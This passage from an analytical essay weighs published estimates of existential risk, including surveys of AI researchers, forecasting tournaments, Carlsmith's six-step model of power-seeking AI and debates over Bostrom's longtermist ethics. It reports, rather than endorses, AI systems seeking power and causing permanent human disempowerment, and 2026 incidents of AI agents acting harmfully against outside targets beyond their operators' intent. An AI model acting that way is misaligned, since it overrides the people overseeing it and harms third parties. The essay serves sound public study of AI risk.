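|---|---|
| AI whose goals do not match ours | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Man-made dangers nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Other man-made dangers, such as dystopias and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
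| Supervolcanic eruptions | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Exploding stars | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

The bottom seven rows of Ord's table cover the dangers for which scientists have the most data, and together they account for about a third of a percentage point of his total of roughly seventeen. The two catch-all rows, for unforeseen and other man-made dangers, add more than five points. A reader who distrusts estimates based on thin evidence will therefore distrust nearly all of the total.

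Ord asked readers not to treat the figures as objective or precise, and wrote that each could easily be three times too high or too low. Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, admired the book but thought this margin far too narrow for the subject. A reader suggested that the factor of three might come from rounding to the nearest power of ten, which can put a number off by at most the square root of ten, or about 3.2. If so, the factor reflects Ord's rounding and is little guide to how wrong he might be. Aird also could not tell whether the AI figure covered only a machine that seizes power, or also a tyrant who uses an obedient machine to do so.

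In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reassessed the biggest risks. He now thought the risk from climate change was lower, because global emissions were heading for the lower half of the range that climate scientists had considered, and because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia, and a collapse in funding for work on arms control. He called the changes in pandemic and AI risk mixed. He gave no new numbers because the old ones were heavily rounded and none had moved far.

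Ord deserves credit for lowering one of the four risks when the evidence improved, since a catastrophist would be expected to find that everything was getting worse. But his caution about new numbers makes his estimate hard to prove wrong, because it is so coarse that a European war, a pandemic and the arrival of ChatGPT did not change it.

### Asking AI researchers

AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, it emailed every author it could find who had published at six leading venues in the previous year, and offered $50 for taking part. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 18,459 of the email addresses worked and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

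Each respondent saw one of three randomly assigned versions of a question about extinction. One version asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. Another limited the question to the next hundred years, and the median was again 5%. The third asked about human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and the median was 10%. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could end humanity, so it can't be more probable than all the ways combined. Yet the median doubled with that wording, though no respondent was being inconsistent, since each saw only one version. The means ranged from 14% to 19%, far above the medians, because a minority gave very high figures.

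The question also covers outcomes other than extinction, and a respondent may have pictured people alive but powerless. Newspapers that report a 5% chance of extinction therefore go beyond what the researchers said.

Wording mattered even more when AI Impacts asked about dates. Respondents in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the year was 2116 when the question was about every occupation. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two questions concern almost the same event, and Grace and her colleagues could not explain the gap of nearly seventy years.

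Critics have also objected to the choice of respondents. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes AI researchers who suspected AI Impacts' survey of a bias towards alarm, because of how it framed its questions and because some of the group's money came from effective altruist funders such as Open Philanthropy. If people who worry about AI are more likely to answer a survey about it, their views will be overrepresented in the results.

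Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. If the figure was 40%, but worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as the others, the true share in the whole group would be about 18%. If they were twice as likely, it would be 25%. A commenter on another forum post, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, did a similar calculation and thought a threefold difference implausibly large, because the invitation described the subject only as progress in AI.

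Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, gave a fuller reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few could have quit over the questions about extinction. Only about one in ten reported a particular interest in the social effects of very intelligent machines. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about those effects gave the same median estimate as everyone else, 5%.

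That last finding makes it unlikely that a few very worried researchers produced the result. It also weakens the survey as evidence about the danger, because people who can hardly remember thinking about a question are not experts on it. If they believe extinction is possible but unlikely, they may well write 5% because it is a familiar small number. Grace doesn't claim that the forecasts are reliable. She argues that the surveys disprove outsiders' old assumption that nobody who worked in AI was worried. The surveys do disprove it, which is worth knowing, but they measure what researchers believe rather than the danger itself.

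Across the whole 2023 sample, 58% gave at least a 5% chance that human-level AI would have extremely bad effects. The share was somewhat lower, at 48%, among those who had spent twenty years or more in their field.

### Specialists against superforecasters

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 89 specialists in subjects such as AI, biology and nuclear weapons, and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to two years ahead. Participants made their own forecasts, then worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another for prize money. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left.

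The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The table lists the extinction figures beside the earlier estimates. Ord's column is not quite comparable, because it covers existential catastrophe of every kind and runs to 2120.

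| Cause | FHI conference, 2008 | Ord, 2020 | Specialists, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 19% | about 17% | 6% | 1% |
| AI | 5% | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |

People closer to the existential-risk institutes tended to give higher total estimates. The exception is nuclear war, where Ord's estimate was well below the tournament specialists' and close to the superforecasters'. He had found no known way for a war with today's arsenals to kill everyone. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30, is more than 300 times the superforecasters' 0.01%.

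Much of the disagreement was about whether anything could kill everybody. Superforecasters' teams argued that the world's eight billion people are widely scattered, with two million living in the Sahara, and that a hostile machine would have little reason to hunt down remote villages. They also remembered decades of failed promises about AI and suspected that the latest progress would fall short too. Those who were more worried answered that AI had progressed quickly, with no clear sign of slowing, and that people would hand control to machines because it was efficient.

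The organisers could not reward participants for being right about 2100, so they paid them for accurately predicting other participants' answers. The people who were best at this gave lower chances of catastrophe from every source, which slightly favours the sceptics. But superforecasters beat the specialists only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

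The specialists were not a neutral sample either. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The organisers had also given everyone a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. This may have pulled some answers up and others down. One participant, whose own figure for extinction by AI was 22%, believed it had pulled some down, and suspected that others didn't want to look crazier than the most worried published author. The quality of the work also varied. Another participant recalled a forecaster who estimated that fewer than a hundred people would ever be born in future.

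The institute also ran a separate survey of the public, which revealed a problem that affects all these estimates. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million, some 750,000 times smaller, when they answered with odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events. An employee of the institute wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team, and thought that specialists and superforecasters would be less prone to it. That is likely, but nobody had tested it, and even a much smaller effect of this kind would be larger than the whole difference between the two groups' estimates.

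*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of argument neither side had materially changed the other's views, even though both had a financial incentive to persuade. The format may be partly to blame, since participants complained about slow written exchanges and too many questions.

### Pinker's case against the doomsayers

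Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, devoted a chapter of *Enlightenment Now* (2018) to existential threats. He argues in the book that human life has improved by nearly every measure, and he thinks that talk of doom hides this progress and does harm of its own. He treats nuclear war and climate change as serious but solvable problems, and objects to listing them with runaway robots.

He argues that the more ways people can imagine things going wrong, the likelier they think it is that something will. Suppose someone thinks of twenty independent disasters and gives each a 5% chance. The chance that at least one happens is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, even if no evidence supports any of the twenty estimates. Sandberg and Bostrom had worried about the same bias in 2008. Combining the chances of separate dangers is valid, though, so if the total is absurd, the individual estimates are wrong.

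Pinker also cites past predictions of disaster. In the late 1990s, experts warned that computers would fail when the year changed to 2000, but very little happened. People who had spent fortunes on repairs took the credit, but Pinker notes that countries and small firms that had hardly prepared fared about as well. He also cites a bet offered in 2002 by Martin Rees, later a co-founder of the Cambridge centre, that by 2020 bioterror or a biological accident would cause a million casualties in a single event.

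The bet supports Pinker less well now than it did when his book came out. Ord said in his 2024 talk that credible investigations were about evenly split on whether Covid-19 had escaped from a laboratory. If it had, Rees was right by a wide margin.

Pinker also complains that false alarms do harm. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely out of fear of weapons that did not exist, and in the 1950s a mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles helped speed up the arms race. People also have limited money and can worry about only so much, and those who believe the world is doomed may see no point in trying to save it. These harms are real, but they are a reason to get the probabilities right, and false reassurance can do harm too.

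### Survivors and small numbers

Defenders of the institutes reply that humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. However dangerous the past was, nobody could look back and find a human extinction, because nobody would be left to look. Statisticians call this survivorship bias. This is a fair reply to the claim that extinction can't happen because it never has, but it doesn't excuse failed forecasts of famine or computer collapse, which many people would have survived.

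For natural hazards, researchers can avoid much of the problem. The FHI paper on natural extinction starts from the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. If nature had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping us out each year, the odds of lasting that long would be less than one in a million, so the true chance is almost certainly lower. At an annual chance of 1 in 87,000, the odds would be about 10%. The paper also compares its result with the extinction rates of other mammals and earlier human species. Its estimate of natural risk is very low, a reassuring result from a leading existential-risk institute.

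The same calculation gives almost no reassurance about new technology. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. By the 10% standard that gave 1 in 87,000 for natural risks, surviving that long rules out only an annual chance of extinction above about 3%. Hardly anyone believes the real figure is close to that, but the record is too short to show it is lower, so their reasons have to come from knowledge of weapons, climate and politics. For advanced AI there is almost no record.

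Another reply is that a low probability isn't necessarily negligible. The tournament's superforecasters were the sceptics, yet their median estimate for extinction by 2100 was still 1 in 100. Asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the various dangers, they gave AI the largest share, as the specialists did. Someone can therefore think that Ord's number is many times too high and still think that his subject needs more attention. This reply is good if the probability is 1 in 100 but very weak if it is 1 in 15 million, and the dispute is partly over which figure is nearer the truth.

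### Thorstad's objections, one estimate at a time

David Thorstad, the philosopher in the Vanderbilt article, has examined individual estimates more closely than Pinker did. He is a former member of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and he argues in his formal work that pessimism about risk can weaken the case for spending to reduce it. In his blog series "Exaggerating the risks", he asked what evidence supported particular numbers. He has since made the argument to a wider audience in *David Thorstad*, an interview on the podcast Bio(un)ethical.

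Ord examined several ways extreme warming might end civilisation and found none convincing, but still put the risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000 in case science had missed something. Thorstad thinks that is high for a mechanism nobody can describe. A very long report by John Halstead, a researcher sympathetic to longtermism, supports Thorstad's view, with a best guess nearer 1 in 100,000. Ord has since lowered his estimate, without saying by how much.

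Thorstad is just as doubtful about pandemics. To end humanity, a germ would have to spread extremely well, kill nearly everyone it infected, and reach islands, ships and isolated villages before anyone could respond. Few people have ever wanted to cause this, and fewer have had the skill. He thinks the estimate of 1 in 30 needs much more support than its defenders have offered in public. They sometimes answer that publishing the details would help terrorists. This may be true, and FHI's work on information hazards explains why, but readers still have to take the number on trust.

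For AI, he challenged a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, which is unusual in showing its full calculation. Carlsmith estimated the chance of each of six steps happening by 2070, assuming the earlier ones had happened. He gave 65% to people being able to build AI systems that plan and act with advanced skills, and 80% to there being strong incentives to do so. He gave 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and 65% to some of the dangerous ones seeking power in harmful ways. He gave 40% to this growing until humanity has lost power for good, and 95% to that outcome being an existential catastrophe. Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the total to more than 10%.

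Thorstad mainly objects to the idea that such systems would seek power. Carlsmith argues that power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad accepts that it is often useful, but says it doesn't follow that a machine would pursue it to the point of disempowering everyone, and that Carlsmith gives too little argument for this crucial step. However, the method may also make the estimate too low. People find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier steps have already happened, so they may give each later step too low a probability, and multiplying six factors below one makes the result smaller still.

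Thorstad sees a pattern across these cases, which he calls a regression to the inscrutable. Estimates of risks that scientists can study, such as climate change, tend to fall as research proceeds, while estimates stay high for the risks that offer the least to study. Ord's table fits this pattern well. Cremer and Kemp object to the field's reliance on such subjective figures.

A statistical effect could produce the same pattern without anyone being biased. Imagine a hundred possible dangers, each with a true chance of one in a million, and a researcher whose guesses can be up to a thousand times too high or too low. The danger ranked highest will probably have an estimate close to one in a thousand, because it was the most overestimated. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse. Researchers who rank threats and then study the top one will tend to pick a threat they have overestimated.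 The effect shrinks if the dangers differ a great deal, and most people would agree that advanced AI is more dangerous than an exploding star. But careful researchers should still lower their highest estimates somewhat, and headline estimates are rarely published with any mention of this adjustment.

These are good reasons to think that many of the published numbers are too high, but they give less support to any particular lower number. Thorstad usually finds that an argument doesn't support the figure attached to it, and the danger could be real even if he is right.

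### What events have begun to test

An estimate of the chance of extinction by AI combines a guess about whether people will build very powerful AI with a guess about what will happen if they do. Ord has explained his 1 in 10 estimate as a 50% chance of human-level AI within a century multiplied by a 20% chance that it then leads to existential catastrophe. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do can be checked against events, and many of the cautious ones have already proved wrong.

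By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than specialists. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across that result and three standard tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and specialists 24.6%.

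AI researchers have also brought their forecasts forward. Grace and colleagues report that survey respondents in 2022 gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2060, and that respondents in 2023 moved the date to 2047. This matters for the charge of catastrophism because people at the institutes had said for years that AI might advance much faster than most experts thought, and on that point they have done better than their critics.

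This does not show that they are right about extinction too. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risk. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, partly because both had been far too hopeful about clean hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Most individuals did no better than a simple rule that current trends would continue.

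Faster AI progress should still raise the low estimates. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave AI a 0.225% chance of causing extinction by 2100, but 1% if human-level AI arrived by 2070. Specialists' estimates rose from 2% to 6% under the same condition. A superforecaster who doubted in 2022 that such AI was coming, and no longer does, should therefore raise their estimate several times over, though only to about 1%.

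No such test exists for the second guess. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), a report that FHI published, describes extinction as a subject where feedback on accuracy is slow and good stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find. Even waiting until 2100 would settle little. If humanity were extinct by then, no one would be left to compare the forecasts. If it survived, someone who had put the risk at 1% would have given that outcome a 99% chance, and someone who had said 10% would have given it a 90% chance, so survival would favour the lower forecast by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1.

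The incidents of 2026 involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, are evidence for some of the middle steps in a calculation like Carlsmith's. In some of them, agents acted harmfully against real outside targets in ways that the people running them had not intended. They show that capable systems can do damaging things nobody asked for and that their makers cannot yet reliably prevent it, which a sceptic could reasonably have called speculation in 2018. They give almost no evidence on whether such behaviour could grow until people can no longer stop it, because people noticed and stopped it. They don't give a rate either, since developers and testers go looking for bad behaviour and the public hears mainly about the cases where they find it. Someone who had put 65% on Carlsmith's fourth step, that some deployed systems would seek power in harmful ways, might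 now reasonably say more, but the 40% on the fifth, that humanity would permanently lose control, is as much a guess as it was in 2021.

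## The value placed on the future, and the fear that it licenses drastic measures

The case for existential-risk research depends on the size of the loss as well as its probability. Bostrom and many of his colleagues consider the loss so large that it can outweigh almost any doubt about the probability. Someone who thinks Ord's estimate of one in six is a thousand times too high can still multiply the probability by the loss and conclude that preventing extinction should come before nearly everything else. Critics fear that the same calculation could be used to justify mass surveillance or a war.

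### Bostrom's arithmetic

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began by estimating how many people the nearby universe could support. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, holds about 10¹³ stars and that ten billion people could live around each. On those figures, humanity loses more than ten trillion possible lives for every second it delays settling the region. If the people were minds simulated on computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

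Bostrom concluded from numbers like these that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speeding up technological progress, even though they seem to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the possible future value, while extinction would lose all of it. Since one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, cutting the risk by a single percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years, at least for someone who wants the largest possible total of happy lives. He had already turned this priority into a rule of thumb in *Existential risks* (2002). The rule, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster.

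In 2013 Nick Bostrom gave a version of the argument that doesn't depend on space travel. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, a billion people can live on it at a time, and each lives for a century. That makes 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁶ future lives. Cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives. By this reckoning, a change in risk too small for anyone to detect is as good as saving a hundred million people for certain.

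He also gave a version with far larger numbers, which Cremer and Kemp quote. If there is a 1% chance of 10⁵⁴ future people, he wrote, then cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. Multiplying his figures gives an answer at least ten billion times bigger than that. The error doesn't change his conclusion, which is a good reason to be uneasy about reasoning with such numbers.

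The conclusion also depends on ethics. *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead's summary of his philosophy dissertation on FHI's website, sets out four judgements behind it: it matters that people exist in the future, each extra period of flourishing is worth no less than the one before, future benefits should not be discounted, and we should maximise expected value even in a one-off gamble with a tiny chance of an enormous prize. Beckstead infers that reducing existential risk is probably the most urgent global priority, ahead of the best health programmes in poor countries.

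A different answer to any of these questions can make the priority an ordinary one. Bostrom considered someone who cares only about people who are alive or will exist anyway. For that person, extinction in 2003 would have taken an average of 40 years of life from each of about six billion people. He placed this terrible disaster in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. But the stakes become astronomical again if some living people might survive long enough to enjoy the settled galaxies, and he thought it unreasonable to put that chance below about 1%. In that case speed matters as well as safety, because people are dying of old age in the meantime.

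### Thorstad's challenge

David Thorstad, whose doubts about particular estimates came up earlier, argues in *High risk, low reward* that reducing existential risk is often no more valuable when the risk is higher. He accepts expected-value reasoning and the importance of future people for the sake of argument, so his case does not depend on rejecting Bostrom's ethics.

He starts from a simple model that Ord devised. Each century of human life has the same value, v. Each century also carries the same chance of extinction, r, and nothing of value follows extinction. Humanity gets through the present century with probability 1 − r, through two centuries with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is the sum:

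v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth only four centuries of human life if existential risk is 20% a century, but 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1%.

Suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged. If humanity survives the century, it gains this century's value, v, plus a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The action raises the chance of survival by fr, so it is worth fr × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on r. A higher risk leaves more danger to remove but a shorter expected future to save, and the two effects cancel.

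Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is thus worth the same as halving it from 2% to 1%. Even eliminating all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century. Cutting the risk by a trillionth is worth a trillionth of a century, and Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

Comparing equal absolute cuts in risk, instead of equal fractional cuts, weakens the pessimist's case further. If v is the value of one century, removing a tenth of a percentage point of risk is worth 0.005v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 0.2%. Assuming that later centuries are worth more raises the value of reducing risk for everyone, but far more for optimists. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries, so that the hundredth is worth a hundred times as much as the first, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v at a 20% risk and 50v at 0.2%.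 If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the figures are 4.5v and 49,950v. If value stays constant, even cutting the risk by a tenth in every century for ever would be worth only five-ninths of a century to someone who put the risk at 20%.

Pessimists can respond with a hypothesis that Thorstad calls the time of perils, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. It holds that the risk is high now, because technology has outrun our ability to manage it, but will fall very low if we survive the next few centuries. Acting now would then be valuable mainly because it raises the chance of reaching the safe period. The table gives Thorstad's figures for cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming a 20% risk per century until the perils end.

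| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

The case for spending heavily to reduce existential risk requires the dangerous period to be short and the time after it to be very safe. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who has the same chance on every day of a year. If both can expect a long life afterwards, the first should spend heavily on surviving. The second will almost certainly die whatever he does, and would do better to enjoy the time he has.

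Thorstad thinks the usual reasons to expect a quick fall in risk are weak. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and more united. But if a country with 5% of the world's people merged with all the others, it would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction, and the pessimist needs far more than that. Others hope to reduce the risk by settling other planets, which would protect us from asteroids but not from the dangers that worry pessimists most. Thorstad doubts that a machine able to control all life on Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists".

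The most developed argument is an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which societies spend more on safety as they grow richer, just as rich countries tend to clean up their air. Thorstad answers that danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, because a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it.

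Thorstad's case has a large gap. In a footnote he sets aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single power able to manage every other risk. He considers the question too big for one paper, but many pessimists rely on this possibility. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive early because it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period after the invention of nanotechnology. The most natural way for pessimists to answer Thorstad's model is therefore to appeal to a machine that they think may kill us, and perhaps to a world under a single guardian, which is close to what critics of drastic measures fear.

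### Replies to the model

Most objections are to the assumption that the risk stays constant. A commenter beneath Thorstad's forum post, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, thought it should be much harder to wipe out a vast civilisation spread across the stars than ten billion people on one planet, and noted that engineers routinely make machines thousands of times safer. Another found it hard to think of any danger that stays as high as one in four for many periods in a row, since illnesses and gunshots, for example, either kill people or pass. Thorstad replied that the risk must fall quickly and keep falling forever, or extinction will eventually come with probability one, and he asked what mechanism would make it do so. A further commenter pointed out that risks driven by technology might rise and fall repeatedly or climb in sudden steps, which would support Thorstad's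 argument.

Uncertainty about the risk also strengthens the longtermist case. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another forum critique, cites the Stern Review's assumption of a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought at least ten times too high. Humanity's chance of lasting another 10,000 years is about 0.005% at Stern's rate and 37% at a tenth of that rate. Someone who finds the two rates equally believable should average these chances, which gives about 18%, the same as a constant annual risk of 0.017%. Over longer periods, the lower rate determines more of the average.

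The same reasoning gives the best reply to Thorstad. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% a century, and gives a 1% chance to it dropping to one in a million after two centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v on the first view and about 16,000v on the second, so the weighted average is about 160v. A time of perils can therefore restore most of the case even if it is unlikely. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, accepts that such considerations may make reducing the risk about a hundred times less valuable, but answers that a hundredth of an astronomical number is still astronomical.

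This reply works, but it makes the case depend almost entirely on the hopeful scenario, whose value can be made as large as anyone likes by assuming a safer future. Cremer and Kemp retell a story philosophers use to illustrate the problem. A stranger tells Pascal that he is a wizard and will grant him a thousand quadrillion happy days in return for his wallet. The chance that he is telling the truth is tiny, but the prize is so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. A 1% chance is much larger than that, and people insure their houses against smaller ones, so the problem here is the enormous value assumed for the future, which nobody has measured.

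The economist Arvo Muñoz Morán has extended the model to let the risk vary and the effects of an action fade at different rates. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* treats the priority as holding under some assumptions and not others. Thorstad's own conclusion is also milder than his title. He allows that some work on existential risk may be cheap enough to justify by its benefits to people alive today, and he has some sympathy with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing its own destruction. He disputes the claim that this work is astronomically more valuable than fighting poverty or disease. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that many longtermists name AI as the leading danger, so doubts about the arguments for that danger should also make other causes look relatively better.

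### What *Democratising Risk* objects to

Thorstad accepts Bostrom's ethics in order to attack his conclusion, while Cremer and Kemp attack the ethics itself and the way researchers have built a field on it. They revised their 2021 paper as a chapter for a 2024 book. In their account, the techno-utopian approach combines the beliefs that a future with the most advanced possible technology could hold enormous value, that failing to reach it is an existential catastrophe, and that we therefore have an overwhelming duty to reach it, if necessary by exceptional means.

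Cremer and Kemp call this an ideal type, a simplified pattern that no single writer has to match. They find it in Bostrom's papers and, in weaker forms, in most of the field's best-known books. That is fair as intellectual history, but it makes the charge harder to apply to any one writer. Ord, for example, can reasonably say that he doesn't share all of Bostrom's views.

Cremer and Kemp argue that few people share these beliefs. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results, and total utilitarians are a small part of that group. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. The field is also concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and its rich donors often hold advisory posts. Cremer and Kemp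 admit that an unpopular view may be correct, but they object to giving a small group so much influence over a question that concerns everyone. As evidence of this influence, they note that a British prime minister has cited Ord and that a vision-setting report by the UN Secretary-General uses the idea of existential risk.

To avoid imposing a view of the good life, Ord left open what humanity's potential is and proposed that we first reach safety and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of the question. Cremer and Kemp find this circular, because if we don't know what our potential is, we can't tell which events would destroy it, so we can't know when we are safe. They make an exception for extinction, which people with very different values can agree to avoid, and would prefer many researchers to study only that.

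They also think the field assesses risk badly. Its researchers list hazards such as pandemics, AI and asteroids, and ask whether each could kill everybody. Climate scientists and disaster researchers also ask who is exposed, how vulnerable they are and how people will respond. A moderate volcanic eruption near critical infrastructure, for example, may do more harm than its size suggests. They argue that looking for a single hazard that could wipe out humanity favours speculative dangers, and that people who do so "will end up writing science fiction", because it is easier to tell a complete story about a machine nobody has built than about the climate, where data constrain the story.

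Cremer and Kemp's most surprising complaint is that the field is too accepting of new technology. If most of the danger comes from new inventions, they argue, researchers should ask how to stop some of them. Bostrom and others usually treat the invention as inevitable and recommend differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can foresee decades ahead which inventions will prove dangerous. They think outright bans may be simpler, and cite weather modification, which the United States tried in the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon. A 1976 treaty banned its hostile use, and research seems to have dwindled. This is an easy case, because weather weapons had never proved very useful. But Cremer and Kemp are asking researchers to consider the kind of ban that technology investors accuse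 the field of demanding.

#### Response risk

Cremer and Kemp base their warning about drastic measures more on history than on philosophy. Governments often respond to a threat by taking emergency powers that outlast the emergency, which Cremer and Kemp call the "Stomp Reflex". Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the act helped to build the surveillance network that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Fear of a sudden nuclear attack led the United States to give its president the sole power to launch a nuclear war. Such powers are easier to justify when the threat is greater, and extinction is the greatest threat. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments had invoked more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. The causation may partly run the other way, since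 a government that is handling a disaster badly has more reason to use such powers.

Critics fear that someone less scrupulous than the researchers will use a theory that holds almost nothing matters compared with survival to justify tyranny. They don't accuse the researchers of wanting this. They compare them to Marx, who did not intend communism to justify dictatorship, though Stalin used it for that.

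Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the ethics of extinction from the science of it, state their moral assumptions openly, borrow better methods from climate science, and recruit people with different backgrounds and values. Above all, they want proposals to go to citizens' assemblies and other democratic bodies before anyone acts on them. They cite evidence that varied groups can solve problems better than uniform groups of abler people, and that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely.

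This is sensible advice even for someone who accepts Bostrom's ethics, because a second opinion is most useful when the stakes are high. But the evidence that democracy is a safeguard is mixed, and they supply some of the contrary evidence themselves. The United States was a democracy when it passed the Patriot Act and gave one person control of its nuclear weapons. A ban on a dangerous technology would also carry response risk. If a few people could build the technology in secret, enforcing the ban would take inspections and perhaps force.

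### Torres and the two buttons

Émile Torres, who once defended longtermism, has called it perhaps the most dangerous secular belief system in the world. Torres objects to a passage where Bostrom described disasters such as the world wars as "mere ripples" on the great sea of life. To illustrate the danger, Torres imagines an altruist who must choose between two buttons. One would save a billion living people from electrocution, and the other would reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe by an almost imperceptible amount. On Bostrom's figures, the altruist should press the second and let the billion die.

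Torres correctly calculates that if 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, cutting existential risk by more than a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point outweighs a billion deaths. Cremer and Kemp agree that the techno-utopian approach could recommend such a trade. They cite Torres and the philosopher Peter Singer for the worry that almost any action might seem justified if it improved our chances of spreading beyond the Earth.

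The objection is older than longtermism, though. Any theory that only adds up good and bad results seems to allow a surgeon to kill one patient and use the organs to save five. Vast future populations make that problem more serious, but they didn't create it. In practice, a policy that killed a billion people would wreck governments and economies and probably raise the chance of extinction, and nobody could know that some other act would lower it by a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. This gives longtermists a reason to reject such killing. But if we can't know the effect of our acts on extinction that precisely, longtermists also can't use such tiny numbers to show that a grant to a research institute does more good than a grant for malaria nets.

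### The Vulnerable World dispute

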